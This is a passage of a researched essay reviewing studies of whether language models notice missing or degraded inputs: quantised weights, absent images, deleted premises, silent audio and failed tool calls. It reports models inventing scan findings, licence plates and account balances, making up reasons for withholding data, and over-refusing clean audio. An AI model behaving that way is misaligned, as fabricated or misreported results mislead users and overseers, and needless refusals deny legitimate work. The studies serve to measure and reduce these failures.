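Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, damaged models to test whether a model's own output helps it notice a fault. They used quantisation, which saves memory by rounding a model's weights, usually 16-bit numbers, to fewer bits. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. The input stays intact, so this damage resembles a stroke more than a failed upload.

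They took four open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and made 8-bit and 4-bit versions of each, using GPTQ, AWQ and rounding to the nearest value. They then asked each version whether it had been internally modified, whether its weights were quantised, and whether those weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. Each question came in 240 wordings, and the models had to answer without step-by-step reasoning.

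The 8-bit versions answered much as the 16-bit originals did. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B answered more often that it was quantised, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed, and results differed widely between methods. Izawa and colleagues attribute the shifts to a general loss of performance, not to awareness.

As a counterpart to the patients' videos, the researchers then put each model's own answer to an ordinary question into the conversation and asked the model about its state again. The models showed no consistent improvement.

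Linear probes helped to explain why. The researchers trained them to tell the three versions of each model apart, where guessing would be right 33% of the time. When all three versions read the same questions, a probe on their activations reached nearly 100% accuracy right after the first quantised layer, and accuracy stayed above 80% to the end of the network. To test whether the versions could also be told apart by their text, they had the undamaged model read answers from all three and trained a probe on its activations. This probe's accuracy was just under 40%.

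That makes the failure of self-observation much less surprising. A video can help a patient because anyone can see that the arm does not move. In this experiment, even an undamaged model could barely find the fault in the text, and the text often had little wrong with it. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 8-bit versions of three of the four models scored on average within 0.2 points of the originals. Some 4-bit versions did far worse. With simple rounding, Qwen3-32B lost 43.3 of its 69.1 points. Seeing its own output might have helped that version, but the main results average it with much milder cases.

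Izawa and colleagues also trained undamaged models to judge precision from text. The models reached only 35–39% accuracy when they saw one answer at a time. When they saw answers from all three versions side by side, they reached 61–63% and picked out the 4-bit answer more than 85% of the time. They could therefore recognise the damage next to an undamaged sample, which a quantised model on its own does not have. This fits the clinical idea that noticing a loss requires something to compare it with.

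Reading the activations worked better, up to a point. The researchers trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights, shared by all three versions of a model. Every version got the same question, so only the activations could reveal the right answer. Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and then reached 100%, even on wordings not used in training. In a control with three identical 16-bit models, accuracy stayed at chance.

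The adapter, however, had learned to recognise particular versions of a model rather than quantisation in general. It failed on quantisation methods absent from its training, labelling every 8-bit model made with AWQ or simple rounding as 16-bit. Adding AWQ to the training did not solve the problem. Even within GPTQ, changing the number of weights in each rounding group sharply reduced its accuracy. Training also made undamaged models more likely to describe themselves as abnormal or quantised.

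The prediction fails in this study, but the test was weak because the text contained little sign of damage. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) describes a test with a more visible fault, in which researchers altered words in the models' own output. The text that followed became less predictable for all 19 models, yet almost no reply stated that someone had replaced a word. Most replies went off course. Those that addressed the oddity usually gave a plausible but false explanation, such as a mistake in the user's question. A hint that named a false-memory phenomenon raised the share of replies that flagged anything from 16% to only 22%.

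Neither result supports the prediction, but a test that more closely matched the video might. Izawa and colleagues presented the text as the model's own earlier turn, whereas some patients judge their condition correctly only from another person's point of view. Researchers could show a badly damaged model its own answers, labelled as someone else's, next to answers from a healthy model.

### Where the analogy breaks down

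Unlike a patient who can remember normal sight, a 4-bit model has no record of how it worked at 16 bits. Izawa and colleagues suggest having the model memorise a fingerprint of its undamaged state and treat any departure from it as an anomaly. They add that patients have damaged monitoring circuits, whereas models "likely never developed them". If so, developers would have to build that monitoring from scratch.

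For missing inputs, the lack of a memory matters less, because each request can supply a new expectation. This also weakens the prediction that models notice partial gaps more easily than total ones. A stroke can damage the expectation along with the sight, but a failed upload damages nothing in the model, and the request still contains the words "this X-ray", which the model can compare with what it received. Models might therefore notice a total gap more easily than a faint or partial one, even if the clinical account is right about people.

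A model can also draw on its input tokens at every step of its answer, because they stay in the context, whereas a patient has to infer the loss from its effects. Lack of access therefore explains a model's mistake less well than a patient's.

Training may also reward answering. If a lucky guess earns credit and reporting a missing input earns none, training will favour guesses, and a model could describe an imaginary X-ray even though it had detected that none arrived. It would then resemble a student who guesses on every exam question they can't answer more than a patient with anosognosia. We cannot tell from a false description alone whether the model failed to detect that the image was missing or detected it and guessed anyway.

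### Can a model introspect at all?

Philosophers disagree about whether a model can use introspection to make claims about its own processing, such as "I answered from the wording alone".

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition under which a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause the report. They asked Google's Gemini for a poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem. Gemini's account included reading the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. They conclude that Gemini was probably imitating human writers.

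They accept a different example. A model's temperature setting controls how random its word choices are. Gemini could not read the setting, but when the temperature was low, it noted that its replies had been consistent and correctly estimated a low temperature. The setting had therefore influenced the report through the text Gemini had written.

Zakharova (2025), in *Missing the Subject*, argues that this is not introspection, and gives three reasons, each meant to be sufficient on its own:

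- Introspection needs a subject that persists over time. A chat consists of separate computations, possibly in different data centres, connected by a written record. A model that talks about its inner life is like a fictional character's diary, which can be rich and convincing although the character does not exist.
- People who feel hungry cannot wonder whether the hungry person is someone else. Gemini relied on text that anyone could read, and it could have judged another model's text in the same way. The question "Someone has a high temperature setting, but is it me?" therefore makes sense for a model.
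- If it were enough to monitor internal states and act on them, a network of thermostats that adjusts the heating and sends updates to a phone would count as introspecting.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) raises a similar objection. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can report their temperature accurately, and the temperature helped cause the report, but they only read it off the thermometer. Zakharova suggests testing whether models judge their own output better than other models' output. According to Izawa and colleagues, Song and colleagues tried this with sampling temperature in 2025 and found no such advantage.

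These objections succeed against the temperature example, but not every self-report rests on public text. In thought injection, researchers add a pattern representing a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it notices anything. *Introspection or entropy?* summarises Anthropic's results with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best settings. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models can detect an anomaly even when they cannot reliably identify it. The shared adapter is another example, because the models gave different correct answers to identical questions.

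In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue for a higher standard: a test of introspection must not be solvable from cues in the input, and it must require the model to represent its own representations. The adapter meets the first requirement but probably not the second, because it only attaches labels to patterns it has encountered before.

A better reply to Zakharova is that knowing about a deficit does not require introspection in her sense. The woman who recognised her paralysis on video learned of it from evidence that anyone in the room could see, even though in principle she could have mistaken another patient for herself. A model could likewise find out that a file is missing by checking the conversation, without having to be a persistent subject.

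Zakharova's argument is stronger against a claim such as "the X-ray would have changed my answer". If the model infers this from its own text, anyone else who reads that text has equally good evidence, so the model's use of "I" should not make the claim more credible.

### Unaware or unconcerned?

Anosognosia may be the wrong comparison if a model can detect a gap in its input but not mention it in the answer. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, proposes that some models show something closer to anosodiaphoria, which is awareness of a deficit without concern about it.

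Fukui, a psychiatrist, planted four contradictions in each of four long documents. One contract, for example, sent all disputes to arbitration in one section and some of them to a Tokyo court in another. Ten model configurations reviewed the documents, either whole or divided among five copies of the model, whose findings went into a single report. The configurations missed 21–38% of the contradictions in whole documents and 74–100% in divided ones, excluding one model that failed the task even with whole documents.

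In one of the divided reviews, Claude Opus 4.7 flagged none of the contract's four contradictions in its closing report. It approved the work and discussed at length whether the group had been fair to an absent colleague. Yet one copy of the model had observed, in private notes that Fukui collected during the task, that several clauses "all fail toward the same party". Fukui concludes that the model saw the defect but did not treat it as important.

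The evidence that the clinical account carries over to a language model is thin. Fukui calls the comparison a behavioural analogue, not a diagnosis, and gives no rate for the behaviour because neither an AI judge nor a keyword search could identify it reliably. The model's private notes describe the contract as one-sided, not contradictory, so the model may never have noticed the contradictions that its report left out. In addition, the defect was in a document, whereas anosodiaphoria concerns a patient's own condition.

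The distinction suggests a test for missing inputs. Suppose a model has described an X-ray that never arrived, and the user then asks whether an image was attached. If the model says no, its behaviour resembles anosodiaphoria. If it insists that there was one, its behaviour is closer to anosognosia. A "no" would still be ambiguous, because the user's question might have prompted the model to check for an image for the first time.

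## What do models do when an image is missing?

In March 2026, Asadi and colleagues at Stanford University published Phantom-0, a test of 200 questions about images that do not exist. On average, leading models of 2025 answered more than 60% of them without mentioning that an image was missing or expressing any doubt. Researchers have since removed the images from several other test sets. Some models never pointed out that the images were missing, while one always did. Much of this variation seems to come from how the request is worded and which answers it allows.

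### The Phantom-0 test

Phantom-0 has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, licence plates, floor plans and satellite pictures. The researchers sent the questions without images through the developers' APIs, the interfaces that let programs use a model. They gave no other instructions and no hint that an image was missing. If a question also made sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image."

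GPT-5 then classified each reply by whether it mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither. This rule is lenient in excluding a hedged description of an imaginary slide, but strict in counting the bare answer "Mars", which describes nothing. Miah and colleagues later used the same judging question in a different test, where the images were blank or unrelated rather than missing.

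Many of the replies were very specific, so a detailed description is not evidence that the model received an image. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, BYR 3342, and counted ninety-eight people in a crowd. Asked what tissue a slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and both listed the features that supposedly identified it. Asked about the same non-existent celestial object, one model identified it as Saturn, another as Mars and a third as the Moon. "They could make very rare, very specific things up," Asadi told Live Science (*AI 'mirages' mean tools used to analyze medical scans could fabricate their findings*, April 2026).

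The prompt's wording strongly affected the mirage rate. Test designers often tell a model to base its statements on the visual evidence, because this improves accuracy when there is an image. When Asadi and colleagues added such an instruction, the mirage rate rose to 90–100%. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised it sharply. Models detected the missing image more often in the developers' own chat apps than through the API, but that advantage disappeared when the researchers added the attachments line.

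This line is false, which partly excuses a model that relies on it. But a real upload can fail in the same way, when the software records an attachment that never reaches the model. The chat apps' better results may therefore not hold when users most need the model to notice that an image is missing.

### Why the invented scans show disease

The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images without giving it any. They asked about five kinds of image: a mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They repeated each request 200 times with different random seeds. The diagnoses tended towards serious disease, including conditions that need urgent follow-up.

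*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, published in October 2026, offers an explanation. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. Standard training penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability. By this measure, the best possible model that ignores images does worse than the best one that uses them by exactly

*I(A; V | Q)* = *H(A | Q)* − *H(A | Q, V)*,

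where *H(A | Q)* is the uncertainty about the answer given only the question, and *H(A | Q, V)* is what remains once the image is known. If the question almost gives the answer away, the difference is close to zero and training has little reason to favour a model that looks. How often this happens varies widely. In the ten domains that *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* tested, having the image added between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points of accuracy.

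This explains why a model might neglect images, but not why it describes absent ones. For that, the paper adds a premise: the training data contain no cases with a missing image, so nothing determines what the model should do with one. Suppose it fills the gap by averaging over the images that such a question usually accompanies:

*p(a | q, ∅)* = ∫ *p(a | q, v)* *p̂(v | q)* d*v* ≈ *p(a | q, v\*)*.

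Here *p̂(v | q)* is the probability the model assigns to image *v* given question *q*, and *v\** is the most probable image. The model then answers as if it had seen *v\**. Since people mostly collect and publish medical images that show something noteworthy, *v\** tends to show disease.

The account fits the skew, but the wording of the requests is a simpler explanation that also fits. Each medical request stated that one image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", which suggests that there is something to diagnose. One Phantom-0 question asked more neutrally whether a chest X-ray had any abnormal findings, and GPT-5 invented a normal X-ray. That is weak evidence because it is a single reply from a different model. Asking Gemini 200 times whether the scan is normal would show how much of the skew comes from the wording.

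### Mirage mode and guess mode

Asadi and colleagues compared two ways of asking GPT-5.1 multiple-choice questions without their images. In mirage mode, they left the instructions unchanged, so the model was still told to answer from the image. In guess mode, they added that the image had been removed and that the model should "take your best guess based on your knowledge" and write down its reason.

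GPT-5.1 scored lower in guess mode than in mirage mode on all three test sets, MicroVQA (microscope images), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects). On MMMU-Pro, it scored lower in guess mode in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two. If the added words made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about once in a thousand times, so the drop is probably real, at least for this model.

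The researchers infer that the model has two modes. In guess mode it cautiously uses what the question openly states, while in mirage mode it behaves as if it had an image and picks up hidden patterns in the questions. This is odd if the model reasons well, because averaging correctly over all the images that might accompany a question would give *p(a | q)*, the best answer obtainable from the text alone. A model that knows the image is missing should give the same answer. The finding therefore suggests that the guess instruction makes GPT-5.1 use the text less well, but there are several possible reasons for that.

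One possible explanation is that "Take your best guess" invites a quick answer, which could be tested by comparing how much the model reasoned in each mode. Another is that the instructions conflicted, because the prompt told the model to answer from the provided image and then said the image had been removed. The request for a reason also changed the task. Finally, the model may have become more cautious and preferred common answers to the specific ones that a question hinted at. This is close to the researchers' description, but it requires only a gradual shift in how the model chooses answers, not a separate regime.

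The comparison changed several things at once, so it cannot separate these explanations. Two more conditions would help:

- Tell the model that the image is missing, but ask it to work out the answer as carefully as it would with the image. If accuracy recovers, knowing about the gap did not cause the drop.
- Ask for a best guess and a reason without mentioning the gap. If accuracy falls anyway, the wording caused at least part of it.

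*Mirage Probes* (June 2026) instead distinguishes between two kinds of mirage, proposing that a model sometimes builds a false image internally and sometimes answers directly from the question's wording. If this is right, the second kind of "mirage mode" may hardly differ from guessing. The evidence comes from open models, and the paper leaves a causal test to future work.

In *JMed48k* (May 2026), Xun, Liu and colleagues removed the images from 2,579 questions in Japanese licensing exams for health professions. GPT-5 declined to answer 11.2% of them and GPT-5 mini 20.3%, often explaining that the figure had not been provided, while most other models declined almost none. The researchers then gave the two models 746 of the declined questions again and told them they could guess. Both answered nearly all of them and were right about 25% of the time, compared with roughly 20% by chance.

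Accuracy was probably low here because the models were guessing on questions they had already declined, rather than because the instruction to guess lowered it, as in other cases. GPT-5 was right about 64% of the time on the imageless questions it did answer. This suggests that it declined the questions it could not answer from the text, which is good evidence that its refusals depend on whether it needs the image.

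### What a score without images shows

The finding that leading models keep 70–80% of their benchmark accuracy without images rests on a ratio that Asadi and colleagues call the mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images.

The mirage score overstates how much a model can work out from the text, because random guesses are sometimes right. On MicroVQA, which has five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and about 44% without, a mirage score of 71%. Random guessing would score 20%, about a third of GPT-5.1's accuracy with images. Subtracting 20 points from both of GPT-5.1's scores lowers the share it kept without images to about 57%.

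Careful test design has not stopped models from answering many visual questions correctly without the images. The designers of MMMU-Pro filtered out questions that text-only models could solve, but the three models for which Asadi and colleagues give counts still answered 45–50% of the benchmark correctly with no images.

In the most extreme result, a small text-only model outscored the leading vision-language models and human radiologists on the private test set of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. Researchers had trained the model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on 100,000 of the benchmark's questions and answers without the X-rays. Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, responded that "you know something is deeply wrong" when this happens.

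The benchmark is flawed, but the result does not show that the leading models ignore X-rays or that radiologists read them badly. The small model was trained on 100,000 examples that showed how the questions were written and which options tended to be right. It also did not treat a missing image as present, since its training and test questions both lacked images.

A correct answer without the image therefore doesn't necessarily show a failure of awareness. In most of these benchmark runs, the instructions required the models to choose exactly one option, which left them no proper way to report that the image was missing. A model does fail when it claims to see a disease in a scan it never received, but accuracy alone does not measure that.

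Scores without images measure how much a test depends on its images. For the commercial models that Xun and colleagues tested, removing images lowered scores by only 5.7 percentage points on questions for physicians but by 39.8 points on questions for public health nurses, although there were just 36 of the latter. Accuracy on endoscopy questions was about 80% with or without the pictures, while accuracy on questions with chemical structures fell from 75% to 37% when the images were removed. A high score on endoscopy questions would therefore be weak evidence that a model can read endoscopy pictures.

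Comparing answers question by question reveals more than comparing the two total scores. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) measures what share of a model's correct answers it repeats when the X-ray is missing or replaced by noise or a photograph of a cat. By the same measure, GPT-5 repeated about two-thirds of its correct answers in the Japanese exams. This does not prove that GPT-5 ignored the images for those questions when it had them, because it may have read them and reached the same answer that the text suggested.

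### The B-Clean filter

Asadi and colleagues propose to repair benchmarks with a filter called B-Clean. It tests several models without images, removes every question that any of them gets right, then gives the models the images and compares them on the remaining questions. When they applied it to GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75% in MMMU-Pro.

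The three-quarters figure includes questions that models may have answered by guessing rather than from the text. If three models guess independently among five options, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The filter would therefore remove about half of a test that nobody could answer without images. With four options, as in the version of MMMU-Pro used here, it would remove about 58%.

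The filter also lowers scores. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below chance. The filter leaves only questions that the model got wrong without the image, so it would score zero if it always repeated those answers. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute measures and recommend using them only to compare the models used in the filtering.

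GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two of the three benchmarks, but the new gaps between them are only about ten questions on one and five on the other, so the comparisons need care. B-Clean is a reasonable way to find questions that do not need their images, but it provides much weaker evidence about which model interprets images best and none about which would detect a failed upload.

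### Are the models playing along?

A critic of Phantom-0 could object that a bare question with no sign of a failed upload encourages a model to answer as if the image were there. It is unusual to send "What is the licence plate number shown?" to an API without a picture, so the model might interpret it as an exam question that has lost its figure, or as a request to make something up.

The objection that models answer as if they were sitting an exam works for some questions but not others. Guessing the most common fracture is sensible, because the guess may earn a mark. But a model has almost no chance of correctly guessing a licence plate or the text of a handwritten note, and Gemini models invented both. It is harder to rule out that the models took the questions as requests for fiction, though none of the invented replies were labelled as fiction.

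One way to test the objection is to add an answer option stating that no image was provided. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) did this with 950 questions about visible defects in AI-generated pictures, after removing the pictures. GPT-5.4 chose that option every time, but Claude Opus 4.6 chose it only 32.1% of the time. Otherwise, Opus 4.6 picked a description of a defect or "none of these".

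Opus 4.6 gained little by answering as if the picture were there, since its choices matched the answer key for only 19.6% of the pictures. Going along with the question's premise is a poor explanation, because the correct reply was one of the listed options and choosing it fit the required format. GPT-5.4's perfect score is less informative than it looks, because the option to say the picture was missing appeared only when that was true, so the test could not detect false alarms. GPT-5.4 also rarely reported defects when the pictures were present, doing so for fewer than 5% of those that had one.

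A stronger test would ask the question in a setting that is clearly not a game. For example, a user could write that they have just uploaded an X-ray of their wrist and need to decide whether to go to hospital. Researchers would run the request with and without the X-ray, and with and without a statement that guesses are unwelcome. If the models stopped inventing X-rays, the Phantom-0 rate would mostly reflect how they interpret a bare question. If they continued, the objection would fail. In either case, a user whose upload fails silently gets the same false report, so the objection affects what the test shows about awareness more than the risk to users.

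### Results on newer models

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of models released since Phantom-0. The researchers wrote questions about experimental results in chemistry, biology and materials science, such as spectra and microscope images, and removed or revised those that seemed answerable from the text, leaving 1,116. They published the benchmark in August 2026 and have since added models from the autumn. When they removed the images, the 28 models tested pointed out the missing image and withheld an answer in only 9.2% of 31,248 replies.

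The average hides very large differences. The table gives results for seven of the models.

| Model | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Withheld an answer because the image was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 37.0% | 12.8% | 51.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% | 19.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.7% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 44.2% | 24.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 36.6% | 20.4% | 6.0% |
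| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.6% | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 54.9% | 31.4% | 0.8% |

OpenAI's newer models withhold an answer more often when the image is missing. GPT-5.5 did so in 13.1% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15.0%, compared with nearly half for the GPT-6 models. Google's and Anthropic's models show no comparable change. Gemini 3.1 Pro withheld an answer in 1.3% of cases, Claude Opus 4.8 in 0.4%, and Claude Opus 5 in none. Stronger models don't necessarily withhold answers more often, since Gemini 4 Argon had the highest accuracy with images but almost never withheld an answer without them.

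The test counts a withheld answer as wrong, which favours Argon's behaviour. Without images, Argon answered 31.4% of the questions correctly, against 19.9% for GPT-6 Astra. But when the questions on which each model withheld an answer for lack of an image are excluded, Astra was right about 38% of the time, compared with 32% for Argon. Astra seems to have withheld answers more often on questions it would have got wrong, though the difference is modest.

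These rates probably understate how often the models noticed that images were missing. The models were instructed to read the images carefully and give the correct answer in a fixed format. If a model remarked that the image was missing and then guessed, Han and colleagues counted the reply as an attempted answer, even though it flagged the gap. Claude Opus 5.5 is a special case because safety refusals left 500 of the questions unanswered even when it had the images. Such refusals do not count as noticing, so its 3.0% may partly reflect its safety filters.

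Open models vary in a similar way. In the no-image run of *OneScene-Bench*, published in October 2026, Gemma-4-31B refused almost half of the questions, while Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B refused none.

These later results don't show whether the original mirage rate of over 60% has fallen, because they count refusals on exam-style questions, whereas Phantom-0 counts confident answers to open questions. A guess that comes with a warning can be neither a refusal nor a confident answer. Running Phantom-0 unchanged on the GPT-6 models, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5 would give a direct comparison.

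## Do models notice missing text, sound or tool results?

Text, sound and tool results can be missing, just as the X-ray was when its upload failed. A maths problem may lack its numbers, a recording may contain no speech, and a database may return nothing. Models often overlook these gaps. They generally do better when the input signals the gap, such as with an error message, but some still answer without mentioning the error.

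### Questions with a missing premise

For part of AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues took maths and science problems from public test sets and deleted everything before the final question. For example, "A baker sells 12 loaves at $3 each. How much does she earn?" would become "How much does she earn?" A second model then judged whether each reply abstained, counting any reply that expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem. The judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of replies.

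The researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even in maths and science, which their training had targeted. They often made up the missing facts, though some of these may have come from training data, since the original problems are public. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed flat on one maths test and fell on another.

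Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct final answers teaches a model to always give an answer. They tested versions of Tülu 3, an open model, from successive stages of its training. The model abstained less often after the last stage, which used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. But for questions with missing context, abstention dropped sharply earlier, when the model learned to imitate example replies, so rewards are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Those examples may have included few incomplete questions.

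Some reasoning training makes models more likely to abstain when a question lacks necessary information. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), leading models abstained on only 18.6–41.4% of such questions. Ordinary reinforcement learning made models detect the missing information and abstain more often, although they still answered some questions after detecting that information was missing. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports better abstention, using a different reward. The choice of reward probably matters more than whether the model reasons.

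### Deleted lines and the limits of attention

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed software changes from the code-sharing site GitHub. The copy of a poem was presented as a recitation by a student who may have skipped some lines. In a number sequence, 117, 121, 125, 129 might become 117, 125, 129.

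Finding what was removed from a text is much easier than noticing a failed upload, because the model knows that something may be missing and has the original for comparison. A short program could do it perfectly. The researchers scored the models by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so a model could not do well by copying out the whole poem. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, averaged 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on numbers and 87.3% on poems but only 30.9% on code.

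Added lines were far easier to find than deleted ones. When the researchers inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset into the poems, three models scored nearly 99.5% at finding them. One of the three, GPT-4.1-mini, had scored 30.2% at finding deleted lines of poetry.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on other tokens. When the model processes token *i*, it gives each available token *j* the weight

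αᵢⱼ = exp(*qᵢ·kⱼ* / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*qᵢ·kₘ* / √*d*).

Here the query *qᵢ* is a list of numbers that the model computes from token *i*. The key *kⱼ* is a similar list computed from token *j*, and *d* is the length of each list. A query can match the keys of an inserted line, but a deleted line has no keys to match. Because the weights add up to one, the attention that a deleted line would have received goes to other tokens.

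To test this, the researchers marked each deletion with "missing line". The average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini.

The result fits the attention explanation but does not establish it. The markers gave the models something to attend to, but they also revealed where the deletions were, which would help a human reader too. Adding decoy markers where nothing was missing would separate the two effects. The complete copy also contains keys for the deleted line, so a model can attend to the line there and look for a match in the edited copy. The high scores on number sequences show that attention does not rule out this comparison.

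Reasoning raised Claude's average score by 2.7 points and Gemini's by 7.6, but the models wrote about 8,000 extra tokens per task, roughly three times the length of the average document. Fu and colleagues think the models may have been rewriting the original to find the omissions.

In practice, nobody can mark a gap without already knowing where it is. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) makes this point about AI judges that check clinical notes. Further checking upheld 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. An automated search for a better prompt settled on one that had the judge work through a list. A judge can list what a note should contain and look for each item, which turns the search for omissions into a series of checks for something present.

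Models face a similar problem when retrieved documents lack the answer. Joren and colleagues graded answers as correct, abstaining or hallucinated, whereas plain accuracy would count both "I don't know" and an invented answer as wrong. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), researchers deleted answers from a collection that a model could search over several turns. The search tool still returned its usual number of passages, so the model had to read them to tell that the answer was missing.

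### Silence and missing recordings

Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, should return an empty transcript when nobody speaks. When *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) tested Whisper on 1,810 clips without speech (42 of quiet rooms, 600 of music and 1,168 of other sounds), the model often wrote a sentence instead.

Estimates of how often Whisper invents text for recordings without speech vary with the audio. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier study in which the large-v3 version did so for 40.3% of recordings. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.9% for the same version on a different set. The invented text often resembles subtitles or polite acknowledgements, which suggests that Whisper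 defaults to phrases common in its training data.

The problem is much rarer in recordings of people talking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* cites another study in which about 1% of transcriptions contained invented content, and roughly 38% of those inventions were potentially harmful or misleading. Invented content was more common for people who pause for longer, as some people with aphasia do. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Someone who reads only the transcript cannot tell an invented sentence from a real one.

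Whisper can leave the transcript blank but cannot explain why, while audio-language models, which answer questions about recordings, can do both. *MECAT* (2025) lists several models' descriptions of two clips without speech. For one clip, MiMo-Audio reported a man saying "Thank you", and Step-Audio 2 mini reported the words "Oh no, I'm sorry." Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni Flash correctly found no speech in either clip. Two clips are too few to show how common each behaviour is. *HalluAudio* (2026) also reports that many models invent fluent speech and some abstain.

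*All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that eight models kept 60–72% of their benchmark scores when the audio was removed entirely. As with images, such scores do not show whether the models noticed that the audio was missing. In *MedMosaic* (2026), a test of medical audio, removing the recordings lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 60.5% to 38.1%. Audio Flamingo 3, which had gained little from the recordings, fell only from 24.1% to 21.0%.

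Multiple-choice tests may also hide the worst failures. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) points out that a model limited to fixed options cannot invent a whole conversation, as a voice assistant can, and that a "none of the above" option is a hint. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (2026) instead replaces a video's soundtrack with silence and asks the model to describe the audio. A model that sees a dog and reports barking has inferred the sound from the picture.

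The same test also asks the model the question with the original soundtrack and counts a claim of silence as an error. This control matters because a model can easily become too cautious. In *AnchorPrompt* (2026), a written instruction made Qwen2.5-Omni answer less often when the audio was completely masked, but the model then also refused up to 33.4% of questions about clean recordings.

### Failed tools and missing files

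An agent is a model that works through a task in steps by calling tools, such as databases and file readers. Each tool returns its result as text. A failed call may return an error message, or it may look like a success.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked models for facts that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K, and made every tool call fail. Some calls returned a server error or a timeout. Others returned the status "ok" with a result that was empty, cut off, outdated, redacted, garbled or missing the necessary field. The researchers classed a reply as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning, or if it gave no value and made up a reason, such as a rule against revealing balances.

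The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave no dishonest replies after explicit errors. When the status was "ok", the rate of dishonest replies was 45.3% for redacted values, 23.3% for garbled ones, 8.1% for empty results and 3.5% for results cut off before the value. When the value was plainly absent, the model usually said so. The highest rates probably overstate how often a user would be misled, because the researchers also counted replies that passed on the useless content, such as "The current balance is #Zx!!", where the user can see that something is wrong.

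Incomplete data can be more dangerous than no data because it looks usable. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes an agent that received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

The researchers ran four models on the same 27 tasks and changed only what the tool returned at one point. The agents gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial but plausible data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned an error message with an explicit denial. With 324 runs per condition, the difference between the last two rates could be due to chance.

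When Kaynar and colleagues made the same models act without written reasoning, fabricated answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% across all the faults they tested. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families and found that the reasoning models noticed tool failures 9.3 percentage points less often. Both findings can be true, because reasoning may help a given model even if the training that produces reasoning models makes them less attentive to failures.

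### Noticing a failure without reporting it

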